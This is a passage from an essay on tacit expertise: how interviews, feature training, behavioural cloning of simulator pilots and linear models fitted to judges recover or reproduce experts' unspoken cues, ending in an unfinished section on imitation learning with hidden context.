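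The experiment weakens the chick sexer as an example of knowledge without reasons, because Carlson could endorse a reason once he saw the sketch. It does not refute reliabilism, since Carlson had sorted chicks reliably for decades before anyone drew the sketch and may have had no comparable reason for his judgements of the rarest types.

The trade had put part of the cue into words long before. In *Poultry Keeping*, a newspaper column of December 1933, Orpington described a tiny white point that was visible in male chicks and absent in females. The novices guessed something similar, and both descriptions fail because some females also have a prominent bead. An early article in Canadian Poultry Magazine advised learners to use both live chicks and a book with photographs, *Sexing Baby Chicks*. Horsey describes training in which teachers point out the diagnostic cues and show examples of confusing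 birds. The five professionals remembered no such instruction, so what sexers could say about the bead may have depended on where and when they trained.

It seems that the cue could be put into words, but that Carlson and the five professionals had done so only loosely or not at all. The evidence does not cover the rare types, which nobody tried to describe in the same way.

### The same method with faces

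Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with chicks. The closest successor concerns forensic facial examiners, who judge whether two photographs show the same person. *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy* (Towler, Keshwa and colleagues, 2021) drew on an earlier study in which examiners rated the similarity of 11 features in pairs of faces. Their ratings of ears and of marks such as scars and freckles best predicted whether the faces belonged to the same person. The examiners also named these as the most useful features, whereas novices favoured the eyes and face shape.

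Towler and colleagues divided 60 students into three groups. One learned to compare ears and marks, another learned to compare the mouth and the shape of the face, and the third read about resolving conflicts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the first group's score rose from 0.83 to 0.88 after about six minutes of training, closing roughly half the gap between novices and examiners. The other two groups showed no reliable change. Yet 65 percent of the students who learned the unhelpful features thought the training made the task easier, compared with 70 percent of those who learned the useful ones. This study is better evidence than the 1987 experiment that the content of the instructions matters, because the 1987 experiment gave no group equally confident but unhelpful advice.

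The benefit was smaller when one face in each pair wore a mask. In *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training*, Carragher, Towler and colleagues (2022) found that training raised accuracy from 72.2 to 75.8 percent, while an untrained group stayed at about 72. The difference between the groups' gains was statistically significant for accuracy, but not for the main measure the researchers had chosen in advance.

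Other tasks may not have a cue as simple as the shape of the bead. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods*, Marris, Perfors and colleagues (2023) had novices grade fat in the liver on a seven-point scale from ultrasound images. The novices first saw an annotated example of the relevant features, then practised on 400 trials with feedback. They improved, but their average error was still almost half a grade larger than the experts'. *The Underappreciated Benefits of Interleaving for Category Learning* reports that giving learners descriptions of features has had mixed results in studies of rock classification. Many features of rocks vary continuously, and learners who concentrate on a few may neglect the rest.

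Experts may also overlook a useful cue. In *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists*, Hahn, Phillips and colleagues (2026) asked 27 specialists to match a hidden face to one of two visible ones while uncovering as few features as possible. Specialists who could choose what to uncover usually chose the ears and rarely the forehead. People who saw only the ears were right 93 percent of the time, and people who saw only the forehead were right 94 percent, although the forehead figure rests on few trials. If an interviewer asked these specialists where to look, they would probably mention the ears but not the forehead.

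## Nurses and surgeons: what structured interviews recover

The signs that a premature baby has an infection appear over hours, in the baby's colour, breathing, temperature and behaviour. A nurse can't circle them in a single photograph, the way Carlson could circle the part that showed a chick's sex. In the late 1980s, researchers began asking nurses about particular premature babies they had looked after.

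These structured interviews were a form of *cognitive task analysis*. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, traces the term to the 1970s, when machines were taking over routine physical work and the usual ways of analysing a job recorded mainly what an observer could see. She cites a review that classified more than 100 methods. According to Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, a researcher usually draws knowledge out of an expert, analyses it, and sets it out in a form other people can use.

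The best-established of these methods is the *critical decision method*, an interview that goes over one real, difficult incident several times. Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor published it in 1989. Klein's company, Klein Associates, used it with nurses, fighter pilots, musicians and women experienced at removing laundry stains.

### Several passes over one incident

The method grew out of the critical incident technique, which John Flanagan described in 1954. As Brown and colleagues explain, Flanagan wanted an account of what people did in a particular event, whereas the newer method uses the event to find out what they were thinking. An interview can take two hours, and usually goes like this:

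1. **Choose an incident.** The interviewer asks for a real case that tested the expert's judgement. New interviewers find this step particularly hard.
2. **Build a timeline.** The expert tells the story, and the interviewer puts the events in order and asks for corrections. They mark the points at which the expert's view of the situation changed.
3. **Probe each of those points.** What did the expert notice? Where did the information come from? How did the case compare with a typical one, and what did the expert expect to happen next?
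4. **Ask about a novice.** What would someone with less experience have missed or done wrong at that point?

The question about novices can bring out knowledge that the expert assumed everyone had, but none of the questions can bring out a cue the expert was never aware of.

Sometimes the missing knowledge is easy to state but unofficial. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting the floors she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., pilots would not take off until after lunch. Hoffman points out that nobody would allow such a rule in a formal operating procedure. An imitator who learned from the manual would therefore lack it.

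### Infections in premature babies

Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter published the best-known application of the method in 1993, in *Critical Decision Method*. They interviewed 17 nurses with an average of about eight years in neonatal intensive care. Experienced nurses could sometimes recognise a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but when first asked how, they could not describe what they were responding to.

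Each nurse first recalled, without help, the signs she used and an incident in which her skill had made a difference. The interviewer then went back over the incident with the probes. The nurses named significantly more signs of illness under questioning than they had unaided, and described them more concretely. Their unaided accounts had left signs out or referred only to a general impression of the baby.

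The researchers found that 25 of the 70 cues the nurses had used to recognise infections did not appear in the medical and nursing literature of the time. Some were the opposite of the signs in adults. An adult with an infection often becomes irritable, but a premature baby may become less so. Klein gives the example of a baby who cries every time someone lifts it onto the scales and then, one day, doesn't. Only someone who knows how that baby usually behaves would notice the change.

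A program built from the textbooks would have lacked more than a third of these cues. This gap differs from the one in the nurses' own accounts, because the nurses could describe the cues when asked properly, but nobody had asked them and published the answers.

The size of the gain from the probes is harder to interpret, because the same nurses gave their unaided accounts first and then answered the probes, so they had more time to remember. Some of the additional signs might have come up in any interview of the same length.

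The project planned to have both experienced and novice nurses judge the validity and usefulness of its results, according to the summary of its federal grant on Grantome, a database of research funding. Militello reports that an independent group of nurses judged findings from these interviews to be accurate, useful and specific. This makes it less likely that the interviewees invented the cues, but nurses who trained in similar places could share a mistaken belief.

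### Signs that mean little on their own

Laura Militello, a colleague of Klein's, used the same method to study necrotizing enterocolitis, a disease in which part of a newborn's bowel dies. According to figures she cites from 1994, it killed 20 to 40 percent of the babies who developed it. Early detection is critical, but the early signs resemble those of an immature digestive system, and nearly every baby on the ward shows some of them at some point.

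Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, interviewed 14 nurses whom their managers had nominated as experts and five with less experience. She asked each nurse for a case in which a suspicion of the disease had proved right, then one in which it was wrong, and one in which the nurse had missed the early signs or attributed them to something else.

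The textbooks already listed the common signs, but they often didn't separate early signs from late ones and covered little outside the abdomen. Militello used the interviews to sort the signs into three groups.

| Group | Signs |
|---|---|
| Early signs in the gut | Growing girth, fluid left in the stomach, hidden blood in the stool, visible loops of bowel, vomiting |
| Signs of infection | Poor circulation, change in colour or activity, more pauses in breathing or slow heartbeats, changing need for oxygen, unstable temperature, "look of the baby" |
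| Late signs in the gut | Sudden worsening of an early sign; a discoloured, hard or tender abdomen; no bowel sounds; visible blood in the stool |

She also worked out how the nurses combined the cues. One or two early gut signs made experienced nurses mildly suspicious, and they began to watch for others. If two or more early gut signs appeared together with signs of infection, the nurses would usually call a doctor or the nurse in charge, who could stop the baby's feeds. Any late sign needed immediate attention. At every stage, the nurses checked the baby's chart for a harmless explanation.

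These are almost rules that a program could follow. In the soybean project, the pathologists named useful cues, but the rules written from their descriptions combined the cues poorly. Here the textbooks had many of the cues, and the interviews added their timing and combination. We don't know whether the nurses described the combination correctly, because Militello did not test the rules on a new set of babies.

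A programmer also couldn't implement the entry "look of the baby." A newcomer could learn from it that the baby's appearance matters, but not what to look for. Even after up to two hours of questioning per nurse, the cue had a name but no description. Photographs or video might have helped, as the pictures did with Carlson.

Militello was surprised to find few differences between the expert and less experienced nurses. She suggests that the less experienced nurses, who had all been nursing for at least two years, may have already learned the strategies. That group had only five nurses, so the study could also have missed a real difference. Either way, the study gives little reason to think that the listed cues separate outstanding nurses from competent ones.

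### Three surgeons and an emergency airway

The nurses' interviews recovered cues that were missing from books. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), a University of Southern California study published in *Academic Medicine*, examines how much experts leave out while teaching cricothyrotomy. In this emergency operation, a surgeon cuts through the front of the neck into the airway of a patient who cannot otherwise breathe.

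In 2010 they filmed three expert surgeons teaching the operation, then interviewed the same surgeons about it. They also interviewed three more surgeons and drew up a "gold standard" list of 46 steps, each an action, a decision or a piece of clinical knowledge. The researchers then checked transcripts of the filmed lessons against the list.

| Type of step | Number on the list | Average number omitted while teaching |
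|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The surgeons often mentioned an action without explaining how to carry it out. On average, they explained how to do only 3.6 of the 27 actions, or 13 percent.

The interviews began with free recall, in which each surgeon described the operation without prompting. They mentioned an average of 20 of the 46 steps, or 44 percent. With prompting, the average rose to 31, or 66 percent. Prompting therefore recovered 11 of the 26 steps that the average surgeon had left out.

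That is a substantial gain, but it is still risky to rely on one expert. An engineer who interviewed only one of these surgeons would have missed about a third of the list, even after the prompts.

The researchers compared the list with transcripts, so they measured only what the surgeons said. A surgeon who silently showed students where to cut may have taught them a step missing from the transcript. This matters less for decisions, because a student who sees the surgeon make one choice cannot see what would have led the surgeon to choose differently.

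Some omissions are almost inevitable because the list combined the knowledge of several people. Suppose three surgeons each describe 20 steps, ten that all three mention and ten that only that surgeon mentions. The combined list has 40 steps, so each surgeon appears to have omitted half of them, even if each description would be enough to perform the operation. Some steps on the combined list may be essential, while others may be one person's habit. Telling them apart requires seeing what happens to patients, or at least to trainees, when someone leaves a step out.

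### Where the 70 percent figure comes from

*Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, Yates, Feldon and Clark's description of a conference course, states that when experts describe how to perform a complex task, they omit about 70 percent of the decisions they make in performing it. This is narrower than the claim writers on training often make, that experts leave out 70 percent of what they know.

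The airway study fits that version, since the surgeons omitted 73 percent of decisions. But that percentage comes from three surgeons and five decisions, so if each surgeon had mentioned one more decision, it would have fallen to about 53 percent. The surgeons omitted 51 percent of actions, which outnumbered the decisions.

In a 1994 study, Chao and Salvendy recorded six expert programmers working on difficult problems, then asked them to explain their strategies. One programmer's explanation covered about 41 percent of the recorded steps in diagnosing a fault, 53 percent in debugging, and 29 percent in interpreting a program. Roughly 70 percent of the steps were missing only in the interpretation task. Pooling all six explanations raised coverage to 87, 88 and 62 percent, respectively.

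Chao and Salvendy compared programmers' explanations with what the programmers had done, while the airway researchers compared surgeons' lessons with what other surgeons had said. Neither study measured how much of a skill is impossible to express. Other programmers supplied much of what one programmer left out, and the surgeons recalled more when an interviewer prompted them.

Johnson (2025), in *Cognitive Task Analysis in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, states the figure more loosely, writing that experts omit "up to 40–70% of key steps or cues" when teaching, and leaves the brackets for the reference empty. Johnson refers to steps or cues instead of decisions, and presents a result from a few tasks as a general fact about experts. A more defensible summary is that experts who describe a procedure unaided often omit half or more of the items on a detailed list, and that the share depends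 on the task, the type of item and who made the list.

### Memory and the interviewer

A nurse who recalls a baby with an infection already knows the outcome. In experiments published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The nurse may therefore remember the baby's pallor as more striking than it seemed at the time, or place her suspicion too early on the timeline.

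Militello cites a 1987 study by Taynor and colleagues in which people described incidents the same way three and five months after their first interview. This suggests the accounts are consistent, but it is weak evidence that they are accurate, because someone who has spent two hours arranging an event into a timeline may well remember the timeline later, including any mistakes in it. A better check would compare the account with a recording or with notes made during the event.

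An interviewer who asks only about infected babies cannot tell whether a cue is a strong or weak sign of infection, even if the nurses remember every case perfectly. If 50 of 1,000 babies have an infection and 45 of those 50 become less active, nurses who describe these cases are likely to mention the drop in activity. But if half of the other 950 babies also become less active, only about one in 12 babies with this sign has an infection.

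Militello sensibly asked nurses about mistaken suspicions and missed cases, which partly remedied the problem by including babies whose signs had misled the nurse. But the interviews could not show how many babies had the signs, stayed well and were forgotten. Nurses may also judge better from patterns of signs than any single sign would suggest, but confirming this would also require a count of cases.

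The analyst is another source of error. Militello divided the nurses' stories into 117 segments, starting a new one whenever a nurse's assessment changed. Two people independently coded 24 of the segments, and one person then coded the rest. She measured the two coders' agreement on the shared 24 with kappa, which is 0 when coders agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.81 for the cues and 0.82 for the nurse's level of concern, but only 0.50 for the nurse's actions.

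The coders mostly agreed about which cues a transcript contained, but they were working from the same words, and another interviewer might have elicited different answers from the nurse. An interviewer who has read the textbooks may ask about the abdomen more often than about the baby's mood. If he asks, "Did you notice a change in colour?", he suggests a cue that the nurse might not have used. The open question "What did you notice?" reduces this risk but may elicit less information.

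### A cheaper interview

The critical decision method requires a skilled interviewer, up to two hours of an expert's time, and many more hours for transcription and analysis. Learning enough about an unfamiliar field to ask good questions can take several weeks. For a time, new interviewers learned the method through an apprenticeship at Klein Associates. The company's researchers needed to put their own skill into words for outsiders, as they were trying to help other experts do.

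The United States Navy wanted something that its own course designers could use. In response, Militello, Hutton and colleagues (1997), in *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology*, developed three shorter interviews:

- In the *task diagram*, the expert divides a job into three to six steps and says which ones require difficult thinking. This takes about 20 minutes and shows the interviewer where to concentrate.
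- The *knowledge audit* asks for brief examples of different aspects of expertise. For instance, has the expert ever walked into a situation and known at once how it had arisen and where it was heading? Have the instruments ever pointed one way and the expert's judgement another? The interviewer then asks about the cues involved and why a novice might find the situation hard.
- For the *simulation interview*, the interviewer provides a difficult scenario, on paper or in a simulator. The expert works through it and then discusses the main decisions, the cues, and the errors a less experienced person might make.

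The results go into a *cognitive demands table*, which lists the difficult parts of the job, the cues and strategies experts use, and the mistakes novices make. The simulation interview also relies less on memory, because the expert has only just dealt with the scenario, and it lets several experts respond to the same case. But a scenario contains only the cues its designer thought to include, and a written one can't reproduce the smell or feel of a patient, which a nurse may rely on.

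To test the methods, Militello's team gave graduate students a six-hour workshop and sent 12 of them to interview firefighters and 11 to interview naval electronic warfare technicians. Experts in the two fields and cognitive psychologists judged that the students had obtained relevant and accurate information about how the firefighters and technicians thought, and had turned it into usable training material. This shows that beginners can quickly learn to collect useful knowledge, but it does not show how much they missed.

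Johnson reviews more recent attempts to save time by having software transcribe and code the interviews, or even conduct them.

### From interviews to training

If interviews recover knowledge that matters, people trained on the results should perform better. *Cognitive Task Analysis-Based Training* (Tofel-Grehl and Feldon, 2013) combined studies of such training and found an average benefit of 0.87 standard deviations over training based on other sources. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person trained on interview results would do better than about 81 percent of people trained on other material. The effect varied considerably with the interview method and the setting, and there were relatively few studies to combine.

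It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the recovered knowledge. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, point out that earlier studies had not separated the source of a course's content from decisions about how to teach it. A team that interviews experts may also organise the lesson better or provide more practice. To isolate the value of the interviews, researchers would have to give both groups equally well-designed courses that differ only in content.

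A project at Cincinnati Children's Hospital used interviews to shape a course on sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can damage the organs and often begins with vague symptoms. The project also shows how hard it is to prove that the course helps patients. Bunger, Taylor and colleagues conducted 14 critical decision interviews with four interns, four senior trainees and six expert physicians. The experts described testing more hypotheses than the novices did, and reported more occasions when something violated their expectations.

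The interviews produced accounts of 23 real incidents. One important cue was capillary refill, the time skin takes to regain its colour after someone presses it. Physicians assessed it in different ways, so the team made a separate inventory of what they looked and felt for. The team then built simulations around the cues. They chilled a mannequin's hands and feet with ice wraps, used a voice modulator so that an instructor could sound like a sick child, and showed trainees videos of changing skin instead of telling them how it looked. They also let the illness develop slowly, because the usual simulations began when the patient was already obviously ill.

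Militello, who led the analysis of the interviews, reports a test in which 18 physicians each worked through three sepsis simulations. They recognised sepsis in 19 of the 54 runs. The odds of recognising it were 2.6 times as high for experts as for novices, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8, so the result is compatible with a large advantage for experts, no advantage, or a disadvantage. The test compared physicians by their existing experience, so it could not show whether the training worked.

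The hospital kept using the scenarios, and by the end of 2022 was running 45 two-hour sessions a year. Its teaching staff thought trainees had become better at recognising sepsis. Staff later missed a series of cases in units the trained residents did not cover, which Militello regards as a natural experiment. But those units differed in other ways, and she gives no rates of missed sepsis for either group. This evidence does not establish her claim that the training improved patient outcomes.

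A test needs the right cues as much as a lesson does. Militello also describes an evaluation of a 30-minute course on faults in tourniquets, the tight bands that stop a limb from bleeding. Learners had to inspect tourniquets on mannequins and correct any errors. The main error was so conspicuous that nearly everyone corrected it, whether or not they had taken the course. The mannequins also didn't bleed, so some of the most important cues were missing from the test.

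In *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method*, Saravanan, Jones and colleagues (2026) interviewed people with this method about how they recognise sepsis, and used the results to write realistic scenarios for nursing students. They separately asked leaders in sepsis care to agree on what a course should contain and how to teach it. Seeking consensus reduces the influence of one interviewee's peculiar habits, but it could also remove a useful cue that only a few people have noticed. The consensus is also based on experts' agreement, without evidence from patients.

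Researchers have even brought the method back to expert systems. Baxter's *Using cognitive task analysis to facilitate the integration of decision support systems* describes work in a neonatal unit to prepare for FLORENCE, a program to advise staff on ventilator settings for babies with breathing difficulties. The researchers used the interviews and an analysis of the ward's work to find out what would make staff accept or reject the program. Staff might ignore even sound advice if it did not fit the way the ward worked.

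### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

An interview can accurately recover a cue that the expert was wrong to use. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein discuss this problem in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, while Klein had studied the successes of firefighters and other experienced professionals. They expected to disagree, but largely agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition.

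Kahneman and Klein argue that skilled intuition depends on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict events, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They argue that nurses and firefighters often work under such conditions, whereas people who pick individual stocks or make long-range political forecasts do not. The expert's confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel equally sure of a judgement in either kind of environment.

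Kahneman and Klein also warn that a professional may have genuine skill in only some parts of a job. An anaesthetist finds out quickly whether a patient has responded to a drug, but a radiologist may never learn whether a diagnosis from a scan was correct. Feedback can also mislead. They repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers and did not wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting the people whose illness he predicted. A critical decision interview would have recorded his method accurately, and his successes would have appeared to support it.

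A neonatal nurse gets better feedback than that, since blood tests often confirm or contradict her suspicion within days, but it is still incomplete. If doctors give antibiotics because of her warning and the baby recovers, a negative test may leave her unsure whether she was wrong or the test missed the infection. Surgeons get little practice at emergency cricothyrotomy because it is rare. Even an expert may have performed it only a few times, with little chance to learn which steps made a difference.

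## Pilots in a flight simulator: copying the behaviour without asking for the reasons

An interviewer can spend two hours on one incident because a nurse makes only a few important judgements in it. A pilot flying a short circuit in a simulator may adjust the controls hundreds of times, and could hardly explain each one. Michie and Camacho (1994), in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, call such skills tacit. They stopped asking for reasons and used behavioural cloning, which starts from recordings of what the skilled person did.

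Donald Michie, who defended rule induction in the soybean dispute, had tried this by 1969. He and R. A. Chambers recorded a person balancing a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Their program, BOXES, divided the situations into "boxes", added up what the person had done in each, and always took the action this experience favoured. In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, Michie quotes their argument that such a copy could outperform its trainer. People handle the same situation differently from one moment to the next, and a single wrong push can drop the pole. The program acts consistently, so the person's errors are "averaged out".

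Michie had also worked on chess endgames, where a specialist could list the half-dozen or so properties that mattered in a position but couldn't explain how he combined them. Behavioural cloning didn't require the expert to supply even the list, although someone still had to decide what to record.

### Ninety flights

In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut and colleagues (1992) applied the method to flying an aircraft in a simulator, which they modified to log the pilot's actions. Three people each flew the same route 30 times, producing about 90,000 recorded events. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) lists seven stages in the route: take off and climb to 2,000 feet, level out, turn right, turn left towards the runway, line up, descend, and land.

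Each event consisted of 20 values, including the airspeed, altitude, compass heading and control settings. For each pilot and each stage, an induction program called C4.5 built four decision trees, which are branching sets of tests that end in an action. One tree controlled the elevator, which raises or lowers the nose. The others controlled the thrust, the flaps and the rollers, which bank the plane. A complete autopilot therefore had 28 trees.

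The elevator tree for one pilot's take-off was very short:

- If the nose is more than 4 degrees above the horizon, keep the elevator level.
- If the nose is lower than that and the plane is standing still, keep the elevator level.
- If the nose is lower than that and the plane is moving, pull back hard.

The nose usually ended up at about 11 degrees because the autopilot's actions took effect after a delay. The pilot's own take-offs reached a similar angle.

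The trees could also work together, though nobody had programmed a link between them. In a simplified version of the left turn, the roller tree banked the plane, and a wing tilt of more than 2 degrees was the elevator tree's cue to pull the nose up.

### What the recording left out

The log recorded that a pilot had pulled the stick, but not what prompted the action or when the pilot noticed it. Bain and Sammut say that researchers should ideally pair each action with the plane's state at the moment of the stimulus, but that they have no way of knowing what the stimulus was. Pilots take at least a second to respond to something sudden, and the time varies considerably. They also anticipate where the plane will be and prepare a response before the stimulus occurs.

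The researchers therefore guessed how long the pilot took to respond. The simulator kept its recent states in memory so that the log could pair each action with the state from that long before the action. The autopilot waited equally long before acting. If the guess was wrong, the program learned to associate the action with readings the pilot had not been responding to. No single delay could be right for a pilot who reacted to some events and anticipated others.

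The pilots also used the scenery. The researchers told them to turn right towards a particular point in the landscape and to begin the left turn at the last grid line on the ground. The log contained a compass heading and a distance instead of the view, but these numbers could replace the landmarks because the landmarks never moved. Other cues may have no substitute in the log, a problem that later researchers analysed mathematically.

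People supplied much more by hand. They divided the flight into stages, chose the variables, grouped each pilot's control settings into ranges, and filtered out the intermediate positions as the stick moved. They simplified each tree until it could no longer control the plane, then used the simplest version that worked. Hand-written code recognised the end of each stage and switched to the next set of trees. The researchers also kept the three pilots' data separate because people fly the same route differently. One pilot might hold a steady altitude with the throttle and another with the elevator.

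The method avoided asking the pilots about their movements, but it still needed people who understood the flight well enough to divide it up.

### Smoother than the pilot, until something changes

The autopilots could complete the flight and flew very smoothly. Bain and Sammut attribute the smoothness to pruning, the step in which C4.5 removes branches that too few examples support. A pilot's log records lapses of attention and the corrections that follow. These are inconsistent, so pruning tends to remove them and leave the pilot's usual response. Researchers called this the "clean-up effect". Michie and Camacho found it again with a simulated F-16. Their autopilot used 72 induced behaviours and controlled the plane more tightly than the person it had learned from.

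Michie summarises a review by Urbančič and Bratko of cloning in four areas: pole balancing, flying, operating cranes and scheduling telephone lines. Researchers had produced successful clones and observed the clean-up effect in all four. But they could not reliably get a successful clone from a given set of recordings, and the clones typically coped poorly with changes to the task. Camacho and Brazdil (2001) likewise write that the 1992 and 1994 flight experiments showed a lack of robustness.

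The weakness comes from learning only which action goes with which situation. Suppose turbulence tilts the plane further than any pilot let it tilt during the recordings. The decision tree still produces an action, since every set of readings leads to some branch, but no example shows that the action is suitable. If the action makes the tilt worse, the next situation will be even further from anything in the recordings. A pilot knows that the wings should be level and can try another way of levelling them, but the clone has no representation of that goal, so it can't choose an action to achieve it.

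Bain and Sammut say that training with disturbances helps to some extent. The recordings then include more recoveries. An exceptionally steady pilot may therefore be a poor model for a clone, because recordings of that pilot would show few recoveries.

Sometimes the clean-up effect causes the failure. Michie describes a version of the pole-balancing task in which players scored mainly by moving the cart back and forth across the middle of the track. The clone stayed near the middle, as the expert usually did, but balanced the pole more consistently. It scored poorly because it made too few errors and corrections to carry the cart across the line. Michie points out that the clone had been given no goal except to mimic the expert.

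### Giving the clone a goal

One solution is to go back to the expert. Bain and Sammut describe a system by Stirling in which an expert rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly each control affected each goal. The system also needed much more precise goals than those in the original experiment. "Turn left" became a bank of 25 degrees, give or take 2, with limits on pitch, airspeed and rate of climb. The system produced smoother and more robust control than behavioural cloning, but it needed much more help from the expert.

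Bain and Sammut tried to learn the goals from the recordings instead. Their system, GRAIL, learned two sets of rules. The first gave the target for a particular point in the flight, such as how high the nose should be at a given height and distance from the runway. The second gave the effects of the controls, such as how quickly a certain elevator setting raised the nose. The system then calculated the change it needed and looked for the control setting that came closest to producing it.

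| | Original method | GRAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off: lines of code | 221 | 65 |
| Take-off: recorded flights | 30 | 1 |
| Landing: lines of code | 8,542 | 680 |
| Landing: recorded flights | 30 | 5 |

GRAIL's rules were much shorter, but it could only approach the runway reasonably well, whereas the original clones could land. Bain and Sammut expected GRAIL to be more robust but had not yet shown this.

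*Learning to Fly Simple and Robust*, by Šuc, Bratko and Sammut, provides better evidence. Their pilots flew a circuit through eight square "windows in the sky", each 200 feet wide, and landed. A program learned how the plane responded to its controls and how the pilots' targets depended on the position of the next window. The rule for turning was only that the further left the window lay, the further left the plane should bank. A similar rule related the height of the window to the pitch of the nose.

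These rules gave directions without amounts. The researchers randomly generated 50 sets of amounts that obeyed the rules and a few common-sense limits, such as not banking when the window was straight ahead. Of the resulting clones, 27 completed the circuit wholly or partially. A partial success meant flying through at least five windows, missing the others by less than 100 feet, and landing.

The researchers then took ten clones that had completed the whole circuit and tested them in conditions absent from the recordings. All ten at least partially completed the circuit in turbulence. Eight did so on a new route with a climbing right turn, which none of the recorded flights contained. Because all ten had already completed the circuit, the test shows how well successful clones coped with change, but not how often a new clone would succeed.

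People still chose the target variables, and the rule for airspeed remained closely tied to the original route. The researchers added the windows because the simulator's scenery offered few useful landmarks. The windows also made the pilots' task easier to record, because the log could then include the direction of what the pilot was aiming at.

It is uncertain how much of flying cannot be put into words. Bain and Sammut describe a system by Shiraz that let trainers correct an autopilot either by helping to write a rule or by taking over the controls. When a rule failed, the system displayed the current readings beside those from the case that had led to the rule, and the trainer identified which differences mattered. With this help, trainers could write rules for most of the flight. Some found it easier to demonstrate the difficult parts, especially landing.

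### Formulas that outpredict the judges they copy

Psychologists had found something like the clean-up effect in judgements that involve no physical skill. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) analysed how 29 clinical psychologists had tried to distinguish psychotic from neurotic patients, using 861 patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that multiplied each score by a weight and added the results. He chose the weights to reproduce the psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

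Goldberg then compared the ratings and the formulas with the diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula had one of 0.31. In 86 percent of cases, the formula did better than the psychologist it modelled. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better 72 percent of the time.

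He also worked out when a formula should win:

formula's advantage = G × E × (1 − J) − C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − J²)

*J* is how closely the formula reproduces the judge's ratings, and *E* is how closely the best possible formula of this kind predicts the diagnoses. *G* is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. *C* measures whether the judge's departures from the formula help predict what the best formula misses. The first part of the equation is the benefit of removing inconsistency, and the second is the loss from removing any useful judgement that a simple sum can't express.

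For the typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68, *E* was 0.46, *J* was 0.77 and *C* was 0.08. Using the formula instead of the psychologist gained about 0.07 by removing inconsistency. It lost just under 0.05 because the psychologist's departures from the formula contained a little insight, so the net gain was nearly 0.03.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than copying one of them. The average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a formula fitted to the average correlated 0.33. Averaging had already cancelled most of the random error, so the formula had little left to remove.

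Later research supports the general result, though it varies between studies. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined studies from medicine, business, education and psychology. They found that formulas fitted to judges were more accurate overall than the judges, with no clear evidence that the advantage depended on the field or on the judge's expertise. In one study, graduate students forecast other students' grades, and replacing them with their formulas raised the correlation between forecast and actual grades by 0.17. In another, clinicians estimated IQ from inkblot tests, and using their formulas instead lowered the correlation between estimated and measured IQ by 0.14 to 0.17.

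A formula can outperform an expert without capturing how the expert weighs the cues. Dawes, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reports several situations in which formulas with random weights beat both the judges and the formulas fitted to them, as long as each weight had the right sign. Similarly, more than half of the randomly generated autopilots could fly the circuit when only the direction of each cue's effect was correct. In both cases, much of the useful knowledge was about which cues to use and the direction of their effects.

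A copy can outperform the person it imitates when that person has a sound policy but applies it inconsistently, though it can't correct a mistake the person makes every time. Goldberg quotes a warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a formula fitted to their decisions will also give that information the wrong weight.

Goldberg's psychologists were also easier to copy than pilots. They judged from the questionnaire scores alone, so the formula had all the information they had. A mistake about one patient did not change the next patient's scores, whereas an autopilot that banks too far has to continue from wherever that puts the plane.

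## A driver whose imitator cannot hear the horn: the theory of missing information

Unlike Goldberg's formulas, many imitators have less information than the expert they copy. A driver may brake because someone nearby sounds a horn. Suppose a system learns to drive from recordings that have pictures but no sound. In those recordings, the driver brakes at some moments and not at others for no visible reason. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) use this example in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* to ask when an imitator can match an expert who had more information.

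The sound of the horn is *hidden context*, information the expert acted on that is missing from the record the imitator learns from. The *imitation gap* is the difference in results between the expert and an imitator that lacks this information.

An imitator can match an expert without observing a cue the expert uses if it can infer that cue from what it does observe. In a simplified version of the example, three numbers describe the traffic in front of the car, behind it and to its side. Each is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the horn sounds if they add up to an odd number. The driver scores 1 for responding when the horn sounds or carrying on when it is silent, and 0 otherwise. A driver who hears the horn always scores 1. An imitator that cannot hear but has cameras facing all three ways also always scores 1, because it can work out from the traffic whether the horn is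 sounding. Without the side camera it averages 0.5 whatever it does, because the total is equally likely to be odd or even whatever the other two numbers are.

Real traffic is less difficult, and a partial view usually gives partial information. The flight recordings were a fortunate case because the recorded numbers could replace the missing landmarks.

### One decision

Suppose an expert must choose between two actions, A and B. A is right 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent. The expert can see which is right and always chooses it, for a score of 1. The record contains the choices but not what the expert saw.

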